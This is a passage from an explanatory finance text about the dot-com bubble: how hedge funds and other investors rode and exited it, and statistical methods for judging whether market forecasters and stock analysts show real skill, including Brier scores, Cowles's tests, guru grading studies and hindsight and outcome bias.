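The end of the insiders' selling bans could also explain the crash, since an insider's sale of existing shares affects the price in the same way as a short sale. The value of shares released from these bans since the start of 1998 rose from $70 billion at the beginning of November 1999 to $270 billion at the end of April 2000. Internet shares fell about 4.5% relative to their sector in the last ten days of a ban, although the prospectus had disclosed when it would end. When a ban ended before the crash, the shares performed nearly 29 points worse in the six months after it than in the six months before.

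Some of the jump to $270 billion came from higher share prices rather than more shares. Griffin and colleagues also found that the timing of the expiring bans fit the crash poorly. The number and value of expiring bans had already risen sharply in August 1999, seven months before the peak, and were slowly declining around the peak itself. For individual companies, 40% of bans ended more than three months before the share price peaked and another 29% more than three months after. The extra supply probably pushed prices down, but it doesn't explain why they started to fall in March.

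### What professional investors did

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines whether informed investors stayed away from technology shares, as they would have if they had merely been afraid to sell short. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and serve wealthy clients and institutions, can sell short and borrow freely, so they are among the investors most likely to bet against a wrong price. The study covers 53 managers, chosen from lists printed before the boom so that later success couldn't influence the choice, and uses the quarterly reports that large investors must file on the shares they own. It defines technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

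When the Nasdaq peaked, these managers had 31% of their stock portfolios in that group, which made up 21% of the whole market. They had cut back earlier in 1999, then raised that proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter, just before the last big rise.

The filings don't list short sales, which might have cancelled out these holdings, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated the funds' net exposure from their monthly returns. An index of funds run by the five largest managers gained about 0.42% for each 1% the market rose, and a further 0.17% for each 1% by which technology shares beat the market. This implies that about half of their net investment in shares was in technology. The funds sold short mostly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. Funds that specialised in short selling were the exception, but they held only about 0.3% of hedge fund assets, and even they did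 not bet specifically against technology until after July 1999.

It is harder to show that the managers knew the shares were overpriced, and the best evidence is their timing. Hedge funds owned 0.54% of the average technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings also beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the quarter after each report, while the managers showed no such skill with their other holdings. But the sample covers only twelve quarters, and luck alone would produce a result that strong perhaps one time in fifteen. Managers who believed in the internet and were good at choosing companies could also have produced this result.

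Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* (2005) mentions research on Hoare's Bank, which also profited by buying into a bubble, the South Sea Bubble in eighteenth-century England. There were no bans on short selling or limits on borrowing shares to short at the time, so a shortage of shares can't explain why the bank bought instead of betting against the bubble.

Hedge funds were too small to have driven the market, and the 53 managers owned about 0.3% of American shares. Griffin and colleagues studied 688 hedge fund firms and every other kind of investor, tracking their trades in Nasdaq computer services companies other than Microsoft. The table shows who made the net purchases, excluding insiders.

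| Buyer | January 1997 to March 2000 | Following twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, on their own decision | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |

The familiar story that amateurs drove up prices while professionals looked on is wrong for these companies as a group, but right for the smallest ones, where individuals did nearly all the buying before the peak. This helps reconcile the table with Ofek and Richardson's finding that institutions owned only 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of others, because most companies are small even though a few large ones account for most of the money.

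Daily trading records show that institutions switched from buying to selling around 8 March 2000, two days before the Nasdaq peaked, while customers of discount brokers kept buying as prices fell. Institutions had also bought shares in the six companies, including Palm, whose prices Lamont and Thaler showed to be plainly wrong. They began selling those shares about twelve days before the mispricing disappeared.

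Griffin and colleagues conclude that professionals rode the boom and then sold together, much as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. The selling in March and April fits that model well, but the following year fits less well, because institutions still made more than a third of the net purchases, about $27 billion, while the sector lost 73% of its value. Independent investment advisers bought heavily in the two quarters after the peak, which suggests that many professionals believed in the companies and weren't trying to time their exit.

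### Tiger Management and the Quantum Fund

Julian Robertson founded Tiger Management in 1980 with $8.8 million. By August 1998 it managed $21 billion and had earned its clients 31.7% a year after fees, compared with 12.7% for the S&P 500. Robertson bought cheap shares, sold expensive ones short and refused to join the internet boom. On 30 March 2000, twenty days after the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that Tiger would close.

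His farewell letter, reprinted in A Letter Day's *Letter #78* (2023), described the technology craze as a "Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse". He admitted that he had no advantage in predicting when it would end and saw "no real indication that a quick end is in sight", although the collapse had already begun.

Tiger's last eighteen months look much like Shleifer and Vishny's model. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that its Jaguar fund had a net short position in technology of about 12% from January 1999 to March 2000. In October 1999 Tiger increased the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six. Jaguar still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. It fell 13.8% in the first two months of 2000 (Karchmer 2000, *Tiger Management closes*).

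The irrational market wasn't the only cause, however. Clients withdrew $7.7 billion after August 1998, about half of the drop from $21 billion to $6 billion, so losses must account for most of the rest. A bet against the Japanese yen lost about $2 billion. Some of the cheap shares were also cheap for good reason. Two of the holdings that Karchmer names later went bankrupt, the car parts maker Federal-Mogul in 2001 and the airline US Airways in 2002.

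Still, Robertson was broadly right about which kind of shares to own. Barber and colleagues found that the shares analysts liked least, mostly those of small and cheap companies, beat the market in 2000. A client who moved from Tiger to a technology fund at the end of 1999 went from poor results to much worse ones.

George Soros's firm took the opposite course. It had made money on internet shares before 1999. Stanley Druckenmiller, its chief investment officer, later told a reporter that in spring 1999 "we were too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble." In the third quarter of 1999 the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%. Its Quantum Fund gained from the final rise and attracted new money while Tiger's clients were leaving.

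Soros's firm was still heavily invested when prices turned. Griffin and colleagues' index of technology shares fell 31.6% between 27 March and 28 April 2000. If the firm still had 60% of its portfolio in similar shares, it lost about 19% of the portfolio's value in that month alone. Clients then began to withdraw money from Quantum as well.

Brunnermeier and Nagel observe that Soros fared better than Tiger because his firm survived, but survival is a low standard. Soros's managers recognised that stocks were overpriced and could bet either way, yet they were wrong twice in a year, first about how soon the boom would end and then about whether they could get out in time. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, only some of the investors who ride a bubble can get out with a profit, and the others take losses when prices fall.

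### Debt, clients and staying out

Investors often quote the saying about solvency as a reason to go along with a rising market. John Hussman, an American fund manager known for warning about high prices, objected to this in *Hussman Weekly Market Comment* in February 2011. Hussman (2011) agreed with the saying but pointed out that only people with debts can become insolvent. It is a warning against borrowing to invest, not a reason to buy overpriced shares. The warning also applies to short sellers, since they owe shares.

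Hussman added that Keynes's own painful lesson came from a falling market. Keynes lost nearly two thirds of his money in the decline that began in the spring of 1937, apparently because he had bought shares with borrowed money. The Australian economist John Quiggin had similarly concluded in *Chasing quotes* (2003) that if a price looks too high, the sensible course is neither to own the asset nor to bet against it.

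For people who invest their own money, this is sound advice about survival, because nobody goes bankrupt by leaving a share alone. Professional managers are less free to follow it because their clients can withdraw money, much as a lender can call in a loan. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, even a fund that doesn't borrow can end up with no money. Robertson wrote that the only way to produce good short-term results in early 2000 was to buy shares he expected to collapse.

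Staying out of an overpriced market can also be costly, even for investors without clients or debts. Hussman thought American shares were overvalued when he wrote, with the S&P 500 at about 1,310. The index ended 2025 at 6,846. An investor who stayed out of shares throughout did not risk insolvency but missed a fivefold rise, before dividends.

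## How long a record must be to show skill

Henry Blodget became famous when Amazon's shares passed his $400 target within three weeks, and Julian Robertson closed Tiger Management after about eighteen bad months. Neither period was long enough to show how well either man judged shares, because luck usually affects returns far more than skill does over a year or two. The length of record needed depends on how large the skill is compared with the luck, and two short formulas give a rough estimate.

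### Years of returns

An analyst's information ratio is the average yearly market-adjusted return of their picks divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. If the picks beat the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the ratio is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, which most professional investors would call good.

An average over many years is steadier than a single year's result. Its standard error, the typical gap between the measured average and the true one, equals the yearly standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

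t = information ratio × √years

An analyst with no skill has about a 2% chance of reaching t = 2, so researchers often treat 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. At a ratio of 0.5, reaching t = 2 takes (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 years.

| True information ratio | Years to reach t = 2 | Chance of trailing the market over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | – | 50% |
| 0.25 | 64 | 29% |
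| 0.5 | 16 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1% |

An analyst with a true ratio of 0.5 typically needs sixteen years to reach t = 2, and half of these analysts would still fall short by then because of worse-than-average luck. Such an analyst also has a 13% chance of trailing the market over five years and about a 6% chance over ten.

Few analysts last that long. *Are all analysts equal?* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2004) reports that the median analyst's record in a large database of earnings forecasts covered about four years. With a ratio of 0.5, four years give t = 1, which an unskilled analyst would reach one time in six. Analysts of internet shares were even harder to judge. If their picks beat the market by 10 points a year with a standard deviation of 40 points, the ratio would be 0.25 and reaching t = 2 would take 64 years.

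The formula also assumes that each year is a separate test. An analyst who looked good in all four years from 1996 to 1999 by favouring small growth stocks may have made one successful bet, not four.

### Right and wrong calls

Many forecasters publish opinions on whether the market will rise or fall but have no portfolio to measure. Their hit rate is the share of calls that were right. If each call is a coin toss, the standard error of the hit rate is 0.5 ÷ √n, where n is the number of calls. With 100 calls that is 5 percentage points, so a forecaster who was right 60% of the time is two standard errors above chance. Reaching two standard errors takes 25 calls at a hit rate of 70%, 400 at 55% and 2,500 at 52%.

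As with returns, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 60% has only about an even chance of passing this test after 100 calls and needs about 220 calls for a five-in-six chance.

To show skill, a forecaster has to beat the success rate of someone who knows nothing, which is often not 50%. American shares have risen in roughly seven calendar years out of ten, so someone who predicts a rise every January will be right about 70% of the time.

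Overlapping calls are weaker evidence of skill than the same number of calls about separate periods. Someone who forecasts the next twelve months every week for two years makes 104 calls, but together they cover only three years of prices. If the market rises throughout, a bullish forecaster gets 104 hits from one long rise.

Calls on similar stocks have the same problem. If the outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, then n calls are worth about this many independent ones:

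n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twenty internet stocks with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair are equivalent to about 1.9 independent stocks (20 ÷ 10.5). Adding more internet stocks with the same correlation never brings that number above 2. Being right about 20 of them in 1999 was therefore about as much evidence of skill as being right about two unrelated stocks.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people guess each year whether the market will rise or fall, and each guess has an even chance of being right. About 500 will be right in the first year, 250 in both of the first two years, and 31 in all five of the first five. After ten years, probably at least one person will still have a perfect record. None of these people has any skill at predicting the market, so about half of the 31 will be wrong in the sixth year.

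How strongly a record suggests skill depends on how the forecaster was found. If someone picks one of the 1,000 forecasters in advance, the chance of that person guessing right five years in a row is 1 in 32, so such a run would be fair evidence of skill. But a newspaper that searches all 1,000 for perfect records after five years is almost certain to find some, even if everyone was guessing.

About 23 of 1,000 records would pass t = 2 by luck, so someone searching them for the best one needs a much higher threshold. A threshold of about 3.9 keeps the chance of even one lucky pass to one in twenty. An analyst with an information ratio of 0.5 would need about 60 years to reach it.

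### What makes a forecast scoreable

Readers can judge whether a forecast came true only if it gives a date and a size, and how wrong it was only if it also gives a probability. *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, cites the strategist Thomas Lee, who forecast on 3 January 2015 that the S&P 500 would be at 2,325 a year later. It closed at 2,012 on 4 January 2016, so his forecast was 16% too high.

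In July 2013 Terry Burnham, a professor at Chapman University, forecast that the Dow Jones average would drop to 5,000 before it topped 20,000. He set no date, so the forecast could have stayed unresolved for decades. It failed in January 2017, when the Dow passed 20,000. The Dow had not dropped below 14,700 since the forecast.

The Dow stood at about 15,500 when Burnham forecast that it would reach 5,000 before 20,000. If prices had no tendency to rise or fall, the chance of that would have been 30%, because 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 20,000 = 15,500. Prices do tend to rise, so the real chance was lower. If Burnham had put the chance at 35%, being wrong would hardly count against him, but at 95% it would count heavily.

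The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that at the start of each year from 1996 to 2002, two forecasters estimated the chance that the Nasdaq would fall that year. A bearish forecaster always said 90%, and a more cautious one always said 40%.

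| Years | Nasdaq | Bear (90%) | Cautious forecaster (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 1999 | Rose each year | 0.81 a year | 0.16 a year |
| 2000 to 2002 | Fell each year | 0.01 a year | 0.36 a year |
| Score at the end of 1999 | | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Score at the end of 2002 | | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The bear predicted all three falls but was also almost certain of a fall in four years when prices rose, and so scored much worse than the cautious forecaster. The cautious forecaster did about as well as someone who always said 50%. Neither forecaster changed their probability from year to year, so neither showed any ability to tell a good year from a bad one.

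Exaggeration worsens a Brier score on average. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But the score doesn't measure the size of the move. The Nasdaq rose 21.6% in 1997 and 85.6% in 1999, and a bear who gave the same odds of a decline in both years would have received the same score for each. A client who had sold short would have lost far more in 1999.

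### Cowles's tests

Alfred Cowles, an American economist, was probably the first to test forecasters systematically. *Eighty-one years later* (Edwards, 2013) describes how he began in 1927 to collect more than 7,500 recommendations by financial publications and share dealings by financial institutions, covering four and a half years. Cowles compared them with the market averages and used playing cards to simulate random portfolios. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) reports the results, and Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes the main figures.

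| Group | What they did | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services | Recommended stocks | 1.43% worse than the average stock |
| 20 fire insurance companies | Bought stocks | 1.20% worse than the average stock |
| 24 financial publications | Forecast the market | 4% worse than random forecasts |

The best records among the 24 publications were hardly better than the best one would expect from luck. The worst were worse than luck could easily explain, though the period may account for that. It ran from January 1928 to mid-1932, close to the bottom of the worst crash in American history. Publications that stayed optimistic throughout made the same mistake, so the 24 records were far from independent tests.

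Cowles also tested the longer record of William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. Over 26 years Hamilton announced 90 changes in the market's direction and was right about 45 of them. An investor who followed him from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% from the Dow. According to *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, later researchers showed that this comparison was flawed because Cowles did not adjust for risk. An investor who sometimes holds cash takes less risk than one who always owns shares, and may reasonably accept a lower return.

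In *Stock Market Forecasting*, Cowles (1944) followed 11 of the publications and services further, seven of them for fifteen and a half years. Many forecasts were so vague that a forecaster could later argue for a different meaning, so two readers independently graded how bullish each one was. Cowles assumed that an investor put all his money in shares after a fully bullish forecast, half after a doubtful one and none after a fully bearish one. His benchmark was an investor who always kept half in shares. If the market rose 10%, an investor following a fully bullish forecast earned 10%, one following a fully bearish forecast earned nothing, and the benchmark investor earned 5%.

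On average the 11 forecasters beat the benchmark by 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% and the worst trailed it by 5.62%, about as symmetric as one would expect from luck. Cowles gave the top result less weight because it was the best of 11. Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and only 1,085 bearish, although the market was falling for more than half the period and prices ended a third lower than they began. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news, so a pessimistic forecaster might not stay in business.

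Cowles then traced the winning service's forecasts back to 1903. Following them for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% from always owning the Dow stocks. If the yearly gap varied by about 10 points, which is only a guess, the information ratio was 0.33 and t was about 2.1. Cowles had picked this service for its success after 1928, so the earlier years are a fairer test, and it did well in those too. But a service that lasted from 1903 to 1928 had probably had some success, so its early record may also reflect selection. Three people wrote the forecasts in turn, so the record reflects their shared method of following the trend rather than one person's judgement.

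Cowles thought the method had a sound basis. In 1,198 pairs of neighbouring months between 1836 and 1935, prices moved in the same direction in both months 748 times, or 62%. That is close to the forecaster's 60%, but with so many observations it is more than eight standard errors above chance, which all but rules out luck. A long record does not correct faulty data, however. In 1960 the economist Holbrook Working showed that averaging the prices within each month creates such runs even in a purely random series, and Cowles revised his conclusions that year.

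### Grading market gurus

The largest modern test is *Guru Grades*, by the investment research firm CXO Advisory. From 2005 to 2012, the firm collected 6,582 forecasts by 68 "gurus", its word for people who regularly forecast the American market in public. It compared each forecast with the S&P 500 over the forecast period, allowing for the market's usual rise. A bullish six-month forecast was wrong if the index gained only 1%, because it normally gains about 4%.

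The gurus' forecasts were right 47% of the time. David Nassar had the best record, with 68% of his 44 forecasts right, and Robert Prechter had the worst, with 21% of his 24. Abby Joseph Cohen, one of the best-known bullish strategists of the 1990s, was right 35% of the time. Gary Shilling, who is credited with the saying that markets can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, was right 37% of the time.

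The spread of the gurus' scores is a better test of skill than the shape of their distribution. CBS News' *Who are the most (least) accurate stock gurus?* pointed out that the scores form a bell curve, as random guesses would, but real differences in skill can produce one too. If every forecast had been an independent coin toss, the gurus' hit rates would have had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, but the actual figure was about 10. Either the gurus differed in ability, or their calls overlapped so much that they amounted to fewer than half as many independent forecasts. CXO Advisory warned that many of the calls did overlap.

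Whether the leaders' records show skill also depends on whether their calls were independent. The best of 68 people who guess at random will typically finish about 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is where Nassar finished. Ken Fisher, with 66% of 120 forecasts right, was 3.6 above, too far for luck to be a good explanation if the calls were independent. If they overlapped so much that they amounted to only 40 independent calls, he was 2.1 above, and luck would be enough to explain his record.

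Bailey and colleagues regraded the same forecasts, giving more weight to longer-range and more specific ones. A forecast for more than nine months ahead counted four times as much as one for the next month or for no stated period, and a specific forecast counted twice as much as a vague one. They assigned the weights with a program that searched for keywords, which they tuned on 14 forecasters they had graded by hand. About two thirds of the forecasts got the lowest weight for time.

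The new weights spread the scores out, and 63% of the gurus scored lower than before. John Buckingham rose from 59% to 79% and took first place, but he had made only 17 forecasts. A score of 79% on that few is at most 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is again about what the luckiest of 68 gurus would achieve by guessing. Bailey and colleagues concluded that some forecasters had done very well, but that most did no better than chance.

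The columnist Nir Kaissar compared Wall Street strategists' year-end targets with the S&P 500 from 1999 to 2016 and found a correlation of 0.76. This is weak evidence of skill, because strategists start from the current price, and repeating last year's price would also have produced a high correlation. The average target was 26.2% too high from 2000 to 2002, 10.6% too low in 2003, and 64.3% too high in 2008.

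CXO Advisory has since begun grading a new set of forecasts, made from 2022 onward. Its *Evidence-based investing research* (2026) reports that 42% of the 1,222 forecasts counted by 2 December 2026 were right. Someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. A bearish call was right only 23% of the time, whoever made it. The two rates don't add up to 100%, presumably because both kinds of call can be wrong when the market barely moves.

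Those rates imply an expected hit rate of 41% for the 21 gurus who had made at least 20 calls, based only on the fact that 47% of their calls were bullish. They were right on 431 of 1,046 calls, also 41%. As a group, then, they showed no ability to choose the right moment to be bullish or bearish.

Eight of them also appear in the earlier study.

| Guru | Right, earlier study | Right, since 2022 | Bullish calls since 2022 |
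|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 90% |
| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 41% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 49% |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 0% |
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 36% |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 13% |

The gurus who scored well before tended to score better again, but with eight people, luck would produce a link this strong about one time in ten. Temperament may explain the link better than skill. The market has mostly risen since 2022, and the three lowest scores in that period belong to three of the four gurus who were least often bullish. In an earlier check over five bearish months, CXO Advisory found that the hit rates of some gurus who never change their minds, both bulls and bears, moved towards the middle.

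### Persistence in stock picking

Skill is easier to detect among stock analysts, because they make many more calls and researchers can compare thousands of them at once. If some analysts are skilled, those who did well in one period should do better than average in the next. Michael Mikhail, Beverly Walther and Richard Willis tested this in 2004, and Kellogg Insight reports that analysts whose recommendations had been profitable tended to stay ahead, while those with poor records tended to keep doing poorly. Chan and colleagues add that investors could not make money by following the earlier winners.

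Their own test used forecasts of company earnings, which are easier to score than ratings. They ranked analysts from 1984 to 2002 by how close their forecasts, made about six months before the end of each company's financial year, came to actual earnings. Of the analysts in the top quarter by past accuracy, 21% were in the top quarter again the next year and 16% in the bottom quarter. Of those in the bottom quarter, 30% stayed there and 21% moved to the top quarter.

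A poor forecaster was as likely as a good one to rank in the top quarter a year later. Analysts who cover only one or two companies probably explain part of this, since a single lucky or unlucky forecast can send them to either end of the ranking. Skill was clearer in which analysts stayed out of the bottom of the ranking. The correlation between one year's score and the next was only 0.08, and the differences in accuracy were usually too small in dollars to matter to an investor.

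In *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, Loh and Stulz (2010) looked for analysts who could visibly move a share price. They studied rating changes from 1994 to 2006, leaving out days when the company itself had news. They counted a change as influential if the price moved in the same direction by more than its normal fluctuations could explain. About 12% of rating changes passed. By chance, about 2.5% would pass, because moves that large happen about 5% of the time and only half would be in the right direction.

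About one analyst in four never made an influential rating change. Loh and Stulz took this as a sign that only some analysts are skilled, but the same figure could arise by chance among equally skilled analysts. If every analyst made 11 rating changes, each with a 12% chance of being influential, 0.88¹¹ = 24% would still have none. Their better evidence is that analysts who had moved a stock's price before were more likely to do it again. But moving a price isn't the same as being right, since investors may react to a famous name.

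Crane and Crotty (2020), in *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?*, reached the most favourable verdict on analysts, identifying the majority as skilled. They treated the whole set of track records as a mixture of groups with different levels of skill and estimated the size of each group, rather than testing each analyst separately.

A simplified example shows why this can find skill that individual tests miss. Among 1,000 analysts with no skill, about 23 would reach t = 2 by luck. If 150 of 1,000 actual analysts do, well over 100 of them must have some skill, though nobody can tell exactly which. The same reasoning applies to smaller values of t. If 700 of the 1,000 have beaten the market when 500 would by luck, many have some skill, including plenty whose own records are too weak to show it.

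Crane and Crotty found a better and a worse group of analysts, and rating changes from both earned positive abnormal returns on average. Analysts in both groups could profitably interpret news, but the better ones were also good at producing new information. More of their rating changes moved prices noticeably, and even their other changes were more informative. Crane and Crotty also classified most research firms as skilled.

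This result is consistent with the weak individual records. A typical analyst may know something useful, but four years of ratings is far too short a record to show that a particular analyst does. The result concerns changes in ratings on single stocks, before trading costs.

### Ratings that changed afterwards

All these tests assume that the record shows what the forecaster published at the time. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, checked this for I/B/E/S, the main database of analysts' ratings. They compared seven copies downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Entries for the years that two copies had in common should have matched, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of them differed from one copy to the next.

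The counts below come from the 2008 draft by Ljungqvist and colleagues, and the published totals differ by a few entries.

| Copies | Entries that differ | Rating altered | Rating deleted | Rating added | Analyst's name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 10.8% | 2,237 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 176 |
| 2001 and 2002 | 8.4% | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 21 |
| 2002 and 2003 | 13.1% | 8,963 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,003 |
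| 2003 and 2004 | 17.4% | 2,412 | 3,969 | 33,339 | 18,064 |
| 2004 and 2005 | 21.7% | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 538 |
| 2005 and 2007 | 1.6% | 131 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 36 |

Thomson Financial, which owned the database, blamed most of the changes on clerical errors. A table translated each broker's terms into the five-point scale. If a broker switched from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might type the new term over the old one. The system could then no longer translate the broker's older ratings, and they disappeared from the next copy of the database. One broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" ratings this way in September 2001, and they did not return until November 2002.

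Between 2003 and 2004 the company mistakenly added ratings that eight research groups had produced by formula. It later removed them, which accounts for much of the jump in deletions. Analysts' names went missing when it reorganised its records of who covered which company.

Brokers themselves requested most of the alterations to past ratings. Firms that had moved to a simpler scale, often after the 2003 settlement, asked Thomson to restate their old ratings on it. They may only have wanted a consistent series, but the database then showed ratings that investors had not seen at the time.

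Star analysts issued 15.3% of the ratings in the 2000 copy but 19.6% of those that had changed by the next copy. Ratings far from the consensus were also more likely to need correction, and these matter most when judging whether an analyst was bold and right.

Ljungqvist and colleagues measured the effect on apparent skill by repeating a standard test on each copy. Every six months they ranked analysts by how their recommended stocks had done in the five days around each rating, then compared the top and bottom fifths over the next six months. In a corrected version of the 2007 copy, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by about 2.5 percentage points per rating. The gap was 15% larger in the 2001 copy and 20.5% larger in the 2002 copy. When the test counted only stars in the top fifth and only non-stars in the bottom fifth, the 2001 copy overstated the gap by 25%.

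Analysts' stock picking was therefore still persistent in the corrected data, but less so than in the faulty copies. Other errors made analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, prices rose by 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected copy, so a researcher who used the 2004 copy would have underestimated the value of upgrades.

Thomson corrected its process in 2007, after Ljungqvist and colleagues had asked about the changes, and Loh and Stulz used the repaired data. Few investors would have noticed a missing "market perform" among several hundred thousand ratings. Public archives offer some protection against such changes. CXO Advisory graded only forecasts that anyone could read for free, partly because regular readers would probably notice if a guru edited an old one.

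## Judging a forecaster who has been wrong for years

Few forecasters have a record long enough to prove skill, but readers still have to decide whether to keep listening. The decision is hardest when a forecaster has given the same advice for years while prices moved the other way.

Investors often say that being early is the same as being wrong, because a client who acted on the advice lost money or missed a gain, and a crash five years later may not make up for it. The opposing view is that a sound judgment can have a bad outcome. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a crash this year at 30% will still see no crash seven times out of ten. The right view of a particular forecaster depends mostly on whether the forecast had a date and how much people lost by following it.

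### How early is too early

Owen Lamont, who studied the prices of 3Com and Palm with Richard Thaler, now manages money at Acadian Asset Management. In *Bubble Watch, Part 4*, he imagines someone who correctly believed in February 1999 that internet stocks were far too expensive. Selling them short would have been a terrible idea, because the Nasdaq then doubled. Buying puts, which are options to sell at a set price until a set date, could have failed too. Puts at February's prices that ran until August 2000 would have expired worthless because the Nasdaq was still far above its February 1999 level, even though the crash had begun in March. The index fell back to that level only around the end of the year.

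A put option has an expiry date, so for its buyer, being early means being wrong. The same is true of a forecaster who gives a date. The forecast "Shares will fall 30% within a year" is wrong if they haven't fallen that much after twelve months, even if they do in the third year.

A forecast without a date can never fail, so the fairer test is what happened to the people who followed it. Someone who sells shares and holds cash comes out ahead only if the price later drops below the level at which they sold. That limits how early a useful warning can be. If shares beat cash by a yearly rate g and then fall by a fraction f, the longest wait that still pays is:

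years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Yearly gain of shares over cash | Fall of 30% | Fall of 50% | Fall of 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 years | 14.2 years | 31.0 years |
| 10% | 3.7 years | 7.3 years | 15.9 years |
| 20% | 2.0 years | 3.8 years | 8.3 years |
| 40% | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |

If a forecaster turns bearish five years too early and stocks beat cash by 10% a year in the meantime, the market must then fall at least 38% for followers who moved to cash to break even with investors who held stocks. If the fall is smaller, the forecast should be judged wrong rather than early.

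The value of a warning also depends on what followers do with it. Suppose four clients each have $100 in the market when they hear the same warning, and the market then climbs from 100 to 160 over four years before halving to 80. Leaving out interest, the client who sold at the warning still has $100, and the one who ignored it has $80. The one who sold, lost patience and bought back at the top has $50. The one who sold and bet the whole $100 on a fall is down $60 at the peak and ends with $120 only if the position stays open.

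Bullish forecasters can also be early. In 2001, Mary Meeker claimed that the leading internet companies would regain their boom value within three years. They did regain it, but it took longer than that.

### Hindsight bias

People who judge an old forecast usually know what happened next, which makes it harder to see what the forecaster could have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to regard a known outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this bias.

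In the first experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about how it ended. Four other groups each read one extra sentence that gave an ending, and for three of those groups the ending was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, using only the facts in the account.

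| Ending | Estimate by readers who didn't know the ending | Estimate by readers who had read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all the accounts, students rated the reported ending as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average, which roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The less likely an ending had seemed, the more the report raised those odds. The reported ending also affected which facts readers thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly irrelevant.

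Asking a second group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome reduced the effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2. A third group guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and was off by 8.7 points in the same direction. So people misjudge both what they would have known and what others knew.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists two failed attempts to repeat the original study and one success. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, from 2025, followed a plan registered in advance. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the doubling.

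If a fair observer in early 1999 would have put the chance of a crash at 30%, and hindsight doubles the odds, someone judging afterwards would put it at 46%. That makes the bears of 1999 look wiser, and the analysts more foolish, than they were. When a market doesn't crash, the same bias makes a reasonable worry look silly. The best defence is to read what other informed people wrote at the time. Brad DeLong, for example, admitted that Shiller's bearish case had seemed compelling in 1996.

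Fischhoff conceded that some change of opinion is justified, because an outcome can teach people something about how often such things happen. The mistake is to think one would have known it beforehand.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out, and it can occur even when the person judging knows the exact odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this bias by giving students every fact the decision-maker had, including the probabilities.

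Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to recommend heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They saw both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count.

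*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The bias was larger than in the original, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes should be irrelevant.

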